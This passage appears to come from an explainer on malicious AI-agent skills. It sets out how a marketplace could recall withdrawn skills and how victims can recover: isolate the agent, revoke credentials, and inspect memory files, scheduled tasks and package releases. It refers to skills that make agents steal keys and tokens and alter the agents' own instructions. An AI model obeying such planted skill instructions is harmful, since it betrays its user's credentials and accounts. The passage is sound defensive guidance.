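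A recall would have to reach the agents that already have the skill installed. The marketplace could publish the hashes of withdrawn versions, and each agent could check its installed skills against them before every session, disable any match and warn the user. This would miss edited copies, since their hashes differ. The warning would also need to include what the skill could have accessed, because disabling the skill doesn't invalidate a stolen key.

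### What a victim should do

The order of recovery matters, because an agent that is still compromised can give away the replacement credentials too.

1. **Isolate the agent.** Stop it, disconnect its machine from the network and turn off anything that would restart it. Don't ask the agent to clean up after itself, since it may still be following the malicious instructions. Keep a copy of the skill and the logs, without running the skill, to help work out what it accessed.

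2. **Revoke and replace every credential the agent could reach.** Do this from a different, clean device. Start with email, password managers and administrator accounts, because a thief can use them to get into others. Include API keys, SSH keys, messaging accounts and browser sessions, even if the skill didn't mention them. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, so sign out of those as well. Nobody can revoke a cryptocurrency wallet key, so move the funds to a new wallet created on the clean device. Check each account for login keys, connected apps or email forwarding rules that the thief may have added.

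3. **Check memory files and scheduled tasks.** Do this before giving the agent any of the new credentials. Removing the skill's folder doesn't undo changes it made elsewhere. Compare the agent's memory and configuration files, its standing instructions and its other skills with a backup made before the installation. Look for scheduled tasks and accepted SSH keys that nobody recognises. If the skill installed an infostealer or another program, reinstall the operating system, because a search may not find everything the program changed.

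Victims who publish software should also check for releases they didn't make. The Paperclip clones collected package registry tokens from developers' computers and automated build systems, and a thief can use these tokens to publish malware under the victim's name.
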